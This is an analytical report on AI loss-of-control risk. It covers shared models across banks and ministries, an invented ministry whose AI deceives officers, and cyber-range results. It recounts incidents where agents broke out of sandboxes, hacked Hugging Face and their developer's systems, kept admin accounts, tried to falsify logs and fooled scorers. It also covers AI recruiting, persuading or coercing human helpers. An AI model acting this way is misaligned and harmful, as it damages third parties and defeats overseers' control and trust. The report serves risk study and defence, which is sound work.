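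The missing figures matter most in defence. The US Defense Department awarded $800 million of contracts to four AI companies in 2025, but that total does not show whether the models may only summarise reports, may propose targets or supply routes for an officer to approve, or may act alone. Armed forces also have old systems that fire without a separate human decision each time, such as the guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, but these are not evidence of delegation to modern AI. Nor does the lack of a figure show that nothing has been delegated, because armed forces have good reasons to keep such permissions secret.

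### Why general-purpose models are different

Narrow automation can do great harm. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. But the software could only trade, and the damage stopped when the firm switched it off. It could not have read the staff's e-mail, found a password and logged in somewhere else.

A general-purpose model can do all those jobs, and developers sell the same model to everyone. One model may draft letters for a bank, summarise alarms for a utility and fix code for a shipping company. If the model is misaligned, so is every copy. Each copy can also notice a useful password or a badly protected account, so one misaligned model could gain footholds in many unconnected organisations.

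A thousand trading programs from a thousand firms are not comparable to this, even taken together. If two firms buy the same faulty program, both copies may fail on the same day, but neither will try to gain access to the power grid.

Copies of a general-purpose model may not need to communicate to act alike. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs that never communicated could gradually come to manipulate prices just by responding repeatedly to one another's trades. Identical models might do this more easily, since each could predict what the others would do in the same situation. But a market gives every participant constant feedback through prices, and copies in a bank and a waterworks would have nothing similar.

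British financial firms have moved quickly towards general-purpose AI models. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks, made up 17% of AI uses. In 2026, generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported. The growth was probably large, though the two figures can't give its exact size because the categories and respondents differ. Meanwhile, the share of firms using any AI rose only from 75% to 86%, so a survey of overall AI use alone would have missed most of the change.

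### One model behind many institutions

In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial firms built their AI workflows on models from outside suppliers. OpenAI supplied 76% of the financial firms, Google 57% and Anthropic 35%, so at least a third must have used both OpenAI and Google. Using both makes it easier for a firm to switch supplier but exposes it to flaws in either company's models.

Suppose ten banks each use an AI agent, and each model has a 1% chance of being misaligned. If every bank uses a different model and the chances are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one bank has a misaligned agent, but practically no chance that all ten do. If they all use the same model, the chance that any bank is affected falls to 1%, but then all ten are affected together. The expected number of affected banks is the same either way, but a payment system can usually cope with trouble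 at one bank and might not cope with trouble at ten.

Each of those banks could look lightly integrated. One might let the agent answer customers, another might have it write code, and a third might let it approve small refunds. A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would find nothing alarming. Only the supplier, or someone who looked across all ten, would see the model's combined access.

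In the British survey, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网. A bank in that position would be unlikely to discover that a model was misaligned. In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI was connecting institutions more closely through shared technologies and providers.

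The published figures show that a single flawed model could be in most of the industry, but not how many payment systems it could reach. Three companies account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that British firms reported, but two banks renting computers in the same data centre can run different models. A firm that "uses OpenAI" may only have given its marketing staff a chatbot. Suppliers also sell several models and replace them every few months, so 76% of firms do not all run the same model at once.

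Concentration also makes flaws easier to correct. If researchers find one, a single supplier can fix or withdraw the model everywhere within hours, which would be impossible with a thousand separate systems. But the supplier has to learn of the flaw in time, and withdrawing the model would interrupt everything that depended on it.

Regulators also depend on the same companies. In the Cambridge survey, 48% of regulators used OpenAI's models, and 31% had deployed or were piloting AI to watch markets for misconduct. If copies of a misaligned model were making suspicious trades, a regulator using the same model to look for those trades could not rely on it to report them. A simple precaution would be to monitor firms with a different model from the one the firms use.

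### Institutional compromise

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways people could lose control of an AI. In the more familiar one, an agent escapes from its developer and gathers money and computing power. In the other, which the paper calls institutional compromise, an organisation gives an AI access to powerful systems for economic or political reasons, and the AI exploits or mishandles that access.

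They illustrate this with an invented defence ministry that buys an AI to manage military supplies. The ministry is in a hurry, so it does little testing before connecting the AI to its stock records, purchasing, transport and budgets. The AI pursues efficiency aggressively, rerouting supplies according to its own view of the threats and buying things that commanders did not intend. When officers question it, it gives explanations that satisfy them but hide how much it is deciding alone. After six months the ministry has adapted to the AI's decisions and cannot override them without disrupting operations. When fighting starts, units at the front run short of supplies.

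Bollinger and colleagues argue that AI systems already have the abilities this requires. As a small example, they cite a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that had a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. They also cite the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which found 698 credible incidents related to scheming in more than 183,000 conversations users had shared publicly.

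The evidence supports some parts of the scenario better than others. The Amazon case shows that an agent can do serious damage with access it already has, but the damage was obvious at once, and the agent may simply have made a bad decision about how to do its job. The Observatory's count does not show how common such behaviour is, because people are more likely to share a conversation in which an AI misbehaves. Neither example comes close to deceiving a ministry's officers for six months while changing its supply lines. Bollinger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested their framework against a confirmed case, because there have been none.

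Limited integration is a good defence against institutional compromise, because the AI has only the access that people gave it. If the ministry had let its AI recommend shipments but not order them, the officers could have refused each one. In this respect, the 2% and 9% figures from British finance are reassuring.

Advice can turn into control without anyone deciding that it should, as when a doctor accepts nearly all of a chatbot's answers. Experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed described operators gradually giving up control in this way as agents proved useful. If the ministry's officers came to approve every shipment its AI recommended, the ministry would still report that the AI only gives advice. Recording how often officers reject the advice would help detect this, though a very low rate might also mean that the advice is good.

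The problem is hard to detect from outside because every action comes from a legitimate account. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for purchases that shift towards fewer suppliers, budgets that drift away from the stated strategy, and contracts that repeatedly widen an AI's role. A new head of purchasing could cause the same changes, so these signs would produce many false alarms. They are probably more useful for choosing which institutions to inspect than for proving that an AI has gone wrong.

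An AI that started this way could also try to get more than the institution gave it, for example by renting outside computers. Outsiders could find traces of this more easily, so a cautious AI might have good reason to stay within its permissions.

### The sectors experts consider most exposed

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each of 24 risks from AI, on a scale from 1 to 5.

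The panel rated information, national security and finance as the most vulnerable sectors. It considered national security extremely vulnerable to weapons, cyberattacks and AI with dangerous capabilities. Its main worries about finance were fraud, security flaws in AI and failures of AI systems. Health care also scored highly on several risks. Agriculture, manufacturing and other sectors that use less AI typically scored 2 or 3.

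One expert thought that the most vulnerable sectors were those where AI is "deeply embedded in critical decision-making". That does not fit well with the British survey, in which very few financial firms let agents make important decisions alone. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because many of the 24 risks do not require a sector to adopt AI. For example, criminals can use AI to defraud a bank that has none. The ratings therefore help show which sectors would be harmed, but they are a poor measure of how much control each sector has given to AI.

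A low score for manufacturing is weak evidence of what a misaligned AI could do with a factory, because the panel averaged over risks such as discrimination and lost jobs. A chemical plant might matter very little for most of those risks but a great deal to an AI trying to make something dangerous.

The panel also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For misalignment, the average was about 17% if governments and companies took no new precautions and 9% if they took practical, cost-effective ones. These estimates may be too high. The experts rated only risks they said they knew about, and people who specialise in a risk may worry about it more than others do. The experts were also not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and Saeri and colleagues note that such specialists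 tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

The panel rated the companies that supply computing power and data for AI among the least vulnerable, with a typical score of 2. That may be right about harm to the companies themselves, but a supplier can pass a problem on to hundreds of banks and utilities without suffering much from it. Its own vulnerability is therefore a poor measure of how closely a regulator should watch it.

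## Tests and incidents in which AI reached systems it was not given

Denying an AI access to a payroll system protects the payroll only if the AI can't get in anyway. When Karnofsky and Lee argued about this in 2022 and 2023, they had to imagine what a capable AI could do. By late 2026, researchers had tested what AI could do, and several AI companies had found that their own models had broken into other people's computers.

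### A simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest network in every run they completed, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) describes the network as belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the network with an American security firm and did not deliberately leave a way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

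Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 runs. All 12 succeeded, so the model's success rate on this network is very likely above 78%.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from doing such work. The network had automatic security software, but no people or AI responding to intruders. It lacked the latest security fixes and one of Windows' standard protections. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

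Zorz adds that the network was small, with no real users or legacy clutter. The lack of clutter probably made it harder to attack, since real companies accumulate forgotten accounts and obsolete software.

The lack of defenders seems the most important of these conditions. In a recent exercise, human testers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA attacked two organisations that run critical infrastructure. Security Affairs' *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* reports that one, a government services body, failed to detect or contain them. The other, a water organisation, spotted them quickly and cut off the affected machines, so the testers had to continue from access they were given inside the network. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the water organisation isolated each of the first three machines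 within 20 minutes, but that once inside, the testers still found routes to its most privileged systems.

Alert defenders might therefore have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra early. But nobody at the government services body noticed an intruder, so AISI's network may have been quite realistic in that respect.

The low cost lets an attacker try many targets. Suppose only one real network in 100 is as poorly watched as AISI's, and the model fails against all the others. At $168 an attempt, each success would cost about $16,800, which is cheap for control of a company's network. But failed attempts would alert some defenders, who might warn others.

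Models have quickly become better at breaking into computer networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in three of ten attempts at a task that would take people about 20 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten attempts, and also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. Eight months after the first of these results, two models could reliably compromise a much better protected network.

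### How often models use access they find

AISI told its models to break in, whereas Anthropic has measured how often its models use access that nobody gave them while working on another task. Anthropic put them in a sandbox (a closed environment for running AI safely) that it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, Help Net Security reported in November 2026.

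That is a large improvement, but companies run many agents. If 100 copies of Mythos 5.2 each met such a gap, and each had an independent 3.1% chance of using it, the chance that at least one would do so is 96%. With Mythos 5, seven copies would have been enough to reach the same probability. The rate should be lower in ordinary work, because most tasks don't come with a weakened sandbox. But Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, so it may behave better in tests than at work.

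### The ROME agent

In *Let It Flow* (2025), researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba describe an early incident involving ROME, an agent they were training on programming and other computer tasks. The agent used some of the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to a computer outside the company, although its tasks called for neither. This happened on and off over several training runs. Alibaba's firewall flagged the activity, which the researchers at first took for an ordinary security problem.

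Alibaba had given the agent the processors it used for mining, so the mining was a misuse of access it already had. The outside connection is closer to a case of the agent gaining access it was not given.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

A much larger incident became known in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, in sandboxes with no internet connection. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, and some of those may be impossible. Many agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

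The AIs found that they could leave one another messages on an internal service that OpenAI had given them for installing software. They used the same service to reach the internet, and from there they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from running commands on one server to having administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

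OpenAI let two METR employees, one of them Cotra, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. OpenAI thinks the agents were looking for solutions to the test, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how it was scored so they could fool the scorer.

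OpenAI dates the break-in at Hugging Face to 11–13 July, but Hugging Face said the activity lasted five days, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July.

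OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents sent so much traffic through the internal service that it went down. OpenAI closed the route they had used and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were on the internet the next day.

The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that detects intruders, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

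### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret information by breaking into a fictional company. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open.

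| Model | What it gained | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security firm's credentials, through harmful software that ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then decided it was still in a simulation |
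| An internal research model | Access to one company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The harmful software was public for about an hour before its host website automatically removed it. Anthropic does not say how long the other intrusions lasted, but the earliest were in April. By the time it disclosed them on 30 July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

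### More cases at OpenAI

OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the July incident and announced better security for its sandboxes on 18 August. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the agent was doing an information-search task, so it was presumably using the chatbot to help with its answers. It gained very little. OpenAI disclosed the case five days later and paused training again.

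By then OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other incidents, including some that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Axios reported in September that tens of thousands of incidents were under review. These are not confirmed break-ins, and many may prove trivial, but with so many under review, OpenAI's records appear to have held far more unexamined behaviour than its first disclosure implied.

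People outside OpenAI found some of the cases. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had turned the wiki into a message board. Researchers also found that agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, according to Fortune (2026).

### Misconfigured tests or a weak barrier

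Anthropic regards its own incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its models did the task they were given, and the prompt had misled them about their environment. They used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and broke into real systems in about one run in 23,500. OpenAI describes a similar case in the same partner's test environment, where a model attacked a real website because it happened to have the same name as the fictional target.

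This is a fair account of why the models did it, though less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the system was real. It is much less reassuring about the barriers they faced. The mistake in the test gave Claude only an internet connection, which almost every commercial agent has anyway. The companies' own security was supposed to protect their databases, and it failed against basic methods.

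OpenAI's incident is harder to blame on a setup mistake. Its agents had no direct internet connection and got one by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Transformer, a publication about AI, called it a textbook case of loss of control. But luck and carelessness also helped the agents. Some Hugging Face users had left their credentials exposed online, and OpenAI's staff had seen an alert two weeks before the attack. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that the agents' ability to combine several flaws and keep going stood out, though they had not invented a wholly new kind of hacking.

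OpenAI also points out that these agents ran without the protections in its products. In later experiments, its usual product instructions cut the rate of attacks on systems outside the agents' task by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The reviewer is the more useful protection against a misaligned AI, which could ignore the instructions. Neither protection helps much if developers leave it out when they test their newest models, which is when they know least about them.

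Hacking tests might also encourage agents to hack, but the agent that contacted a chatbot in September was only searching for information. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* quotes a case of a model with conflicting instructions about where to post its research results. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so it could post them publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

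The incidents are therefore good evidence that withholding access is a weak barrier when a system is connected to the internet and nobody is watching it closely, but poor evidence about well-defended systems. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time against AISI's network, yet it took part in the attack on Hugging Face, partly by repeating a technique that another agent had used. Real targets can be easier than AISI's test, and agents that share their discoveries can do more than any of them alone.

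Slow integration would not have protected Hugging Face, which had never delegated anything to these agents. It could have helped at OpenAI, which had given its agents a shared tool for installing software. The tool seemed harmless, but the agents escaped through it.

The incidents also do not show AIs trying to gain power. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means a model developing malicious goals of its own. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they did so conspicuously, sending more than 70,000 messages and files on one board. An AI with a longer-term goal would have reason to be less conspicuous. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what models can reach than of how easily people would notice a model that was trying to hide.

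### From breaking in to staying in

An intruder that breaks into a computer system has a foothold only if its access survives repairs such as new passwords and rebuilt machines. Access survives when nobody finds it or nobody can remove all of it. To gain lasting control, an AI must also run somewhere that people can't switch off.

AISI's test ended when the model gained administrative control, so it did not measure whether the model could have kept that control. The OpenAI incident is more informative on this question. On 26 June, an agent created an account for itself on the internal service, which let agents return at any time. OpenAI found the account and took the service offline on 5 July, so the agents' access lasted nine days. After the July attack, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

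On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to become administrators again. They could create new administrator credentials at will, so they did not need to hide anything in the system. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes similar behavior in tests, where one model saved time and money by building on a different model's progress. Access can therefore outlast the agent that gained it, and a company that stops one agent but leaves its notes and passwords in place may have made the next agent's job easier.

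Agents have also tried to preserve information where they had no special privileges. When the administrator of the German wiki began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ", according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. This gained the agent a little time, but the administrator could still delete the page.

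All of these agents kept running on OpenAI's computers while they sent commands to Hugging Face's servers. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) notes that no agents left OpenAI's network. METR found that activity on the message board dropped sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI knew about the attack. Most of the agents stopped working because their test runs ended, even though they had control of another company's servers.

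Anthropic likewise found no case in which Claude copied itself elsewhere. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an e-mail account, but it couldn't pay for one. It tried several ways of getting the money, without success, and then found an e-mail provider that didn't require a number. Karnofsky imagined AIs that made money by trading and rented their own servers. Mythos 5 is still some way from that, even though it can break into a security firm. However, it was looking for a password in a test and had no reason to build up savings.

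Keeping a foothold also involves hiding, and the evidence on whether agents can do this is changing. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list begun before the July attack, includes 25 cases in which an agent knowingly exceeded its task and deceived someone. The agent did not take effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the logs in any of these cases. By July, agents were doing extensive research on how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR's investigators found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Even by OpenAI's account, the agents were trying, and the logs survived because of how OpenAI had stored them.

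An AI might not need to hide if detection is poor. Nobody noticed Anthropic's earliest incidents for about three months, until Anthropic itself looked. If a model had created a spare administrator account at one of those companies in April, the account might well have still been there in July.

Even without a foothold, thirteen hours of administrative access to a hospital group or a payment company would be enough to delete a lot of data. Stopping a power station would usually also require reaching the control systems, which models have so far done only in simulations. Takeover is much further from anything these agents did, because OpenAI could end their runs, remove their accounts and rebuild its machines, and the agents had no other computers to continue from.

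RAND recommends testing models against active defenders. To measure lasting control, such a test would have to start where AISI's ended, with the model already having administrator access, and record how long it could keep that access once the defenders knew it was there.

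## People as intermediaries

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no computers of their own to move to, but a helper outside OpenAI could have rented one for them. People can do physical work that an AI lacks the machines for, such as carrying boxes and plugging in cables, and they have permissions it lacks, through keys, bank accounts and staff badges. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, warns that an agent able to hire people can buy physical presence, access that depends on identity, or social influence, and so get past the limits of its software.

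### Paid, persuaded, deceived or coerced

Suppose a company orders a technician to switch off a misaligned AI's server. To keep the server running, the AI could pay her, persuade her that switching it off would be wrong, deceive her with an e-mail that seems to come from her manager, or coerce her by threatening to reveal that she lied on her job application.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) makes similar distinctions. Rational persuasion gives people reasons and evidence to weigh. Manipulation gets around their reasoning, and deception is a form of manipulation that works by causing false beliefs. Coercion forcibly narrows people's choices.

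The differences between paying, deceiving, coercing and persuading people matter because each kind of help ends differently. A paid technician stops helping when the payments stop. A deceived one stops when she phones her manager and learns the truth. A coerced one has a strong reason to go to the police, and the threat is worthless once her employer knows the truth. A technician who sincerely believed in the AI's cause might help it for years without pay and tell nobody, so persuasion would be the most useful of the four to an AI, if it worked that well.

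There is a fair amount of evidence on payment and persuasion, less on deception, and almost none on coercion, which nobody could ethically test on unsuspecting people.

### A marketplace where agents hire people

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people for errands and other tasks. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). An agent can connect to the site through MCP, a standard that many agents use to access tools, or through an ordinary programming interface. The agent can then search for workers, post a task and pay through the site.

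*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) is the first study of the site. It is based on all 303 public listings, downloaded on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) were posted programmatically, through MCP or the API, and the rest through the website. The median price was $25 per worker. A single listing could ask for hundreds of people, so the 303 listings offered 12,049 places.

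Two coders read every listing separately and agreed closely about which ones raised security concerns. They sorted these into six kinds of abuse, including account fraud, impersonation, gathering information about places or people, and fake social media activity. The six groups contain about 35 listings, but Mehta and Deshkumar counted 51 as abuse when they tested screening rules, so the share of abusive listings was between 12% and 17%. That is not unusually high. In older research they cite, about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where people hire people, involved abuse.

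Seven simple rules, such as searching for certain phrases, caught all 51 with one false alarm. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labelling these. Still, RentAHuman apparently had no such screening at the time.

A listing posted by software does not prove that an AI decided to hire anyone, because a person can write a short program that posts listings or tell an agent exactly what to post. Mehta and Deshkumar found good signs of automation: one account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, and one system told workers to send results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer. These signs show that software posted the listings, but not whether a person or an AI decided to post them. An agent called Clawdia asked for someone to meet a particular person at the door of a venue in Barcelona at 19:30 with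 a cold soft drink, which sounds more like an owner showing off an agent than an agent with its own plans.

The workers knew even less about who had posted the listings. The site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels.

A second study gives a lower figure for agents. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings from 31 May, nearly all on RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labelled as posted by people, 72 as posted by agents or bots, and 31 as "other". This does not show that agents became less active after February, because Mehta and Deshkumar counted channels, while YeckehZaare counted labels that nobody can verify. But Liteplo himself told El País that people who run or use agents post most of the listings (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *Hire a human*).

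### Plenty of workers, little work

Very few of the places offered in February had a worker. Mehta and Deshkumar put the share at 0.8% in one part of their paper, but figures in another part imply about 2.4%. Of 37 listings marked "completed", 35 showed no worker.

Someone may still have done the work. One of the two researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application or paid. Some posters may have been getting small tasks done for free by people who hoped to be hired.

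The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent two days offering to work for AI agents and made nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He asked for $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him, so he started applying for tasks. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. He then took a taxi to a job putting up flyers, but the flyers were not ready. Every task turned out to be advertising for AI startups.

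By the end of May, posters had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings in YeckehZaare's sample, though YeckehZaare warns against treating the cancellations as failures. One rival site had a single listing and another had none. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* repeats Liteplo's claim of 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks, or four cents per user. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* now advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

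Agents have not yet hired many people this way because there are too few employers. Many people want the work, and the median listing in February had 29 applicants. An AI with money would have found people willing to run errands for it, and it could also pose as a human customer on existing freelance sites, which are much larger.

### How persuasive AI is

AI can now argue more persuasively in writing than most people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a person, typically for 14 minutes. The AIs moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional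 canvassers.

The AIs seem to have won mainly by writing more. They wrote nearly 300 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words. When the researchers made the AIs write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the AIs did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with a chat about something else. Talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence.

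Most of the effect wore off. Five to ten months later, the AIs' influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after four and a half months the researchers could not detect any effect on donations. An earlier set of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. This fading would matter little to an AI that needed help for an afternoon. An AI that needed a loyal helper for a year would probably have to keep talking to them, but a chatbot that somebody uses every day would do that anyway.

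Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and e-mail addresses. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already sympathised with the cause.

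The first of these experiments also included a more tedious task, in which people could click on a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the cause. The AI got them to click only 2.3 more times on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when one of the eight petitions was excluded. The AI could get many people to do something quick that they were already partly inclined to do, but it had little success getting them to do dull work.

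Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and tested it on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. People who talked to the model about investment were more likely to stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy than people who read information cards, but talking to it about health supplements had no clear effect on what people did. Telling the model to manipulate people about public policy raised the share of its replies that contained manipulative tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make it detectably more persuasive.

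*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden goals steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions. This comes closer to the worrying case, but Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically let participants come to real harm.

This is very different from recruiting someone to act against their own interests. The participants risked a pound or some unwanted e-mail, while the technician who leaves the server running could lose her job. They had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas a stranger can just delete a long message from an unknown sender.

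The average effect does not capture the full risk, though, because an AI looking for accomplices could rely on people who are unusually willing to help. Nobody knows what proportion of people would take a serious risk for an AI after enough conversation, but if it were one in 10,000, a chatbot with 10 million users could find 1,000 of them. An experiment with 7,000 participants would have only about an even chance of including even one, and observing who donated £1 would not identify that person.

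### Attachment to AI

Some people might help an AI because they are fond of it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment with versions of an AI that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees. The relationship-seeking versions increased every measure of attachment, with the largest increases from moderately relationship-seeking ones. Users' distress at being separated from the AI rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking ones.

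A chatbot's design matters in other ways too. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which emotional dependence varied with whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot and what they talked about. People who trusted it more at the start became more dependent. Severe effects seem to be uncommon. In the *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 14.8% of participants reported at least one of five symptoms of dependence at the end of the study.

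*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that AI companions make people want to look after them as well as be comforted by them. Someone who felt that way might plausibly try to save a companion from being shut down, even by breaking the law. But these studies measured feelings and habits, such as missing a chatbot, and not what people would risk for one.

People's attachment to an AI is most useful to one they already talk to every day, whereas an AI that had escaped onto a rented server would have to start with strangers. Keeping AI out of power stations would not prevent these attachments, because they form on phones and at home.

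### Whether helpers would notice and report

Lee expected workers to report a secret robot factory, and he is probably right. But some people will do small errands without being told why. Pérez Colomé describes a listing that paid €9 to walk slowly in circles in front of Porto City Hall for ten minutes and record a video. Somebody did the task even though the listing gave no reason for it.

People also apply for work that looks dishonest. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, a listing for creating accounts in bulk drew 87 applications, and one connected with impersonating a job candidate drew 72. We can't tell how many people saw these listings and complained, since complaints would be private. But an employer who needs three people doesn't need honest people to apply, as long as none of them gets the listing removed.

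Human criminals already rely on other people as intermediaries. Real Estate News (2026) reports that rental fraudsters use freelancers and gig workers to get past safety checks, and that the head of trust and safety at one rental company expects them to do so more often.

Helpers may also be poor at spotting lies. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between how many of a speaker's claims were false and whether the listener felt lied to.

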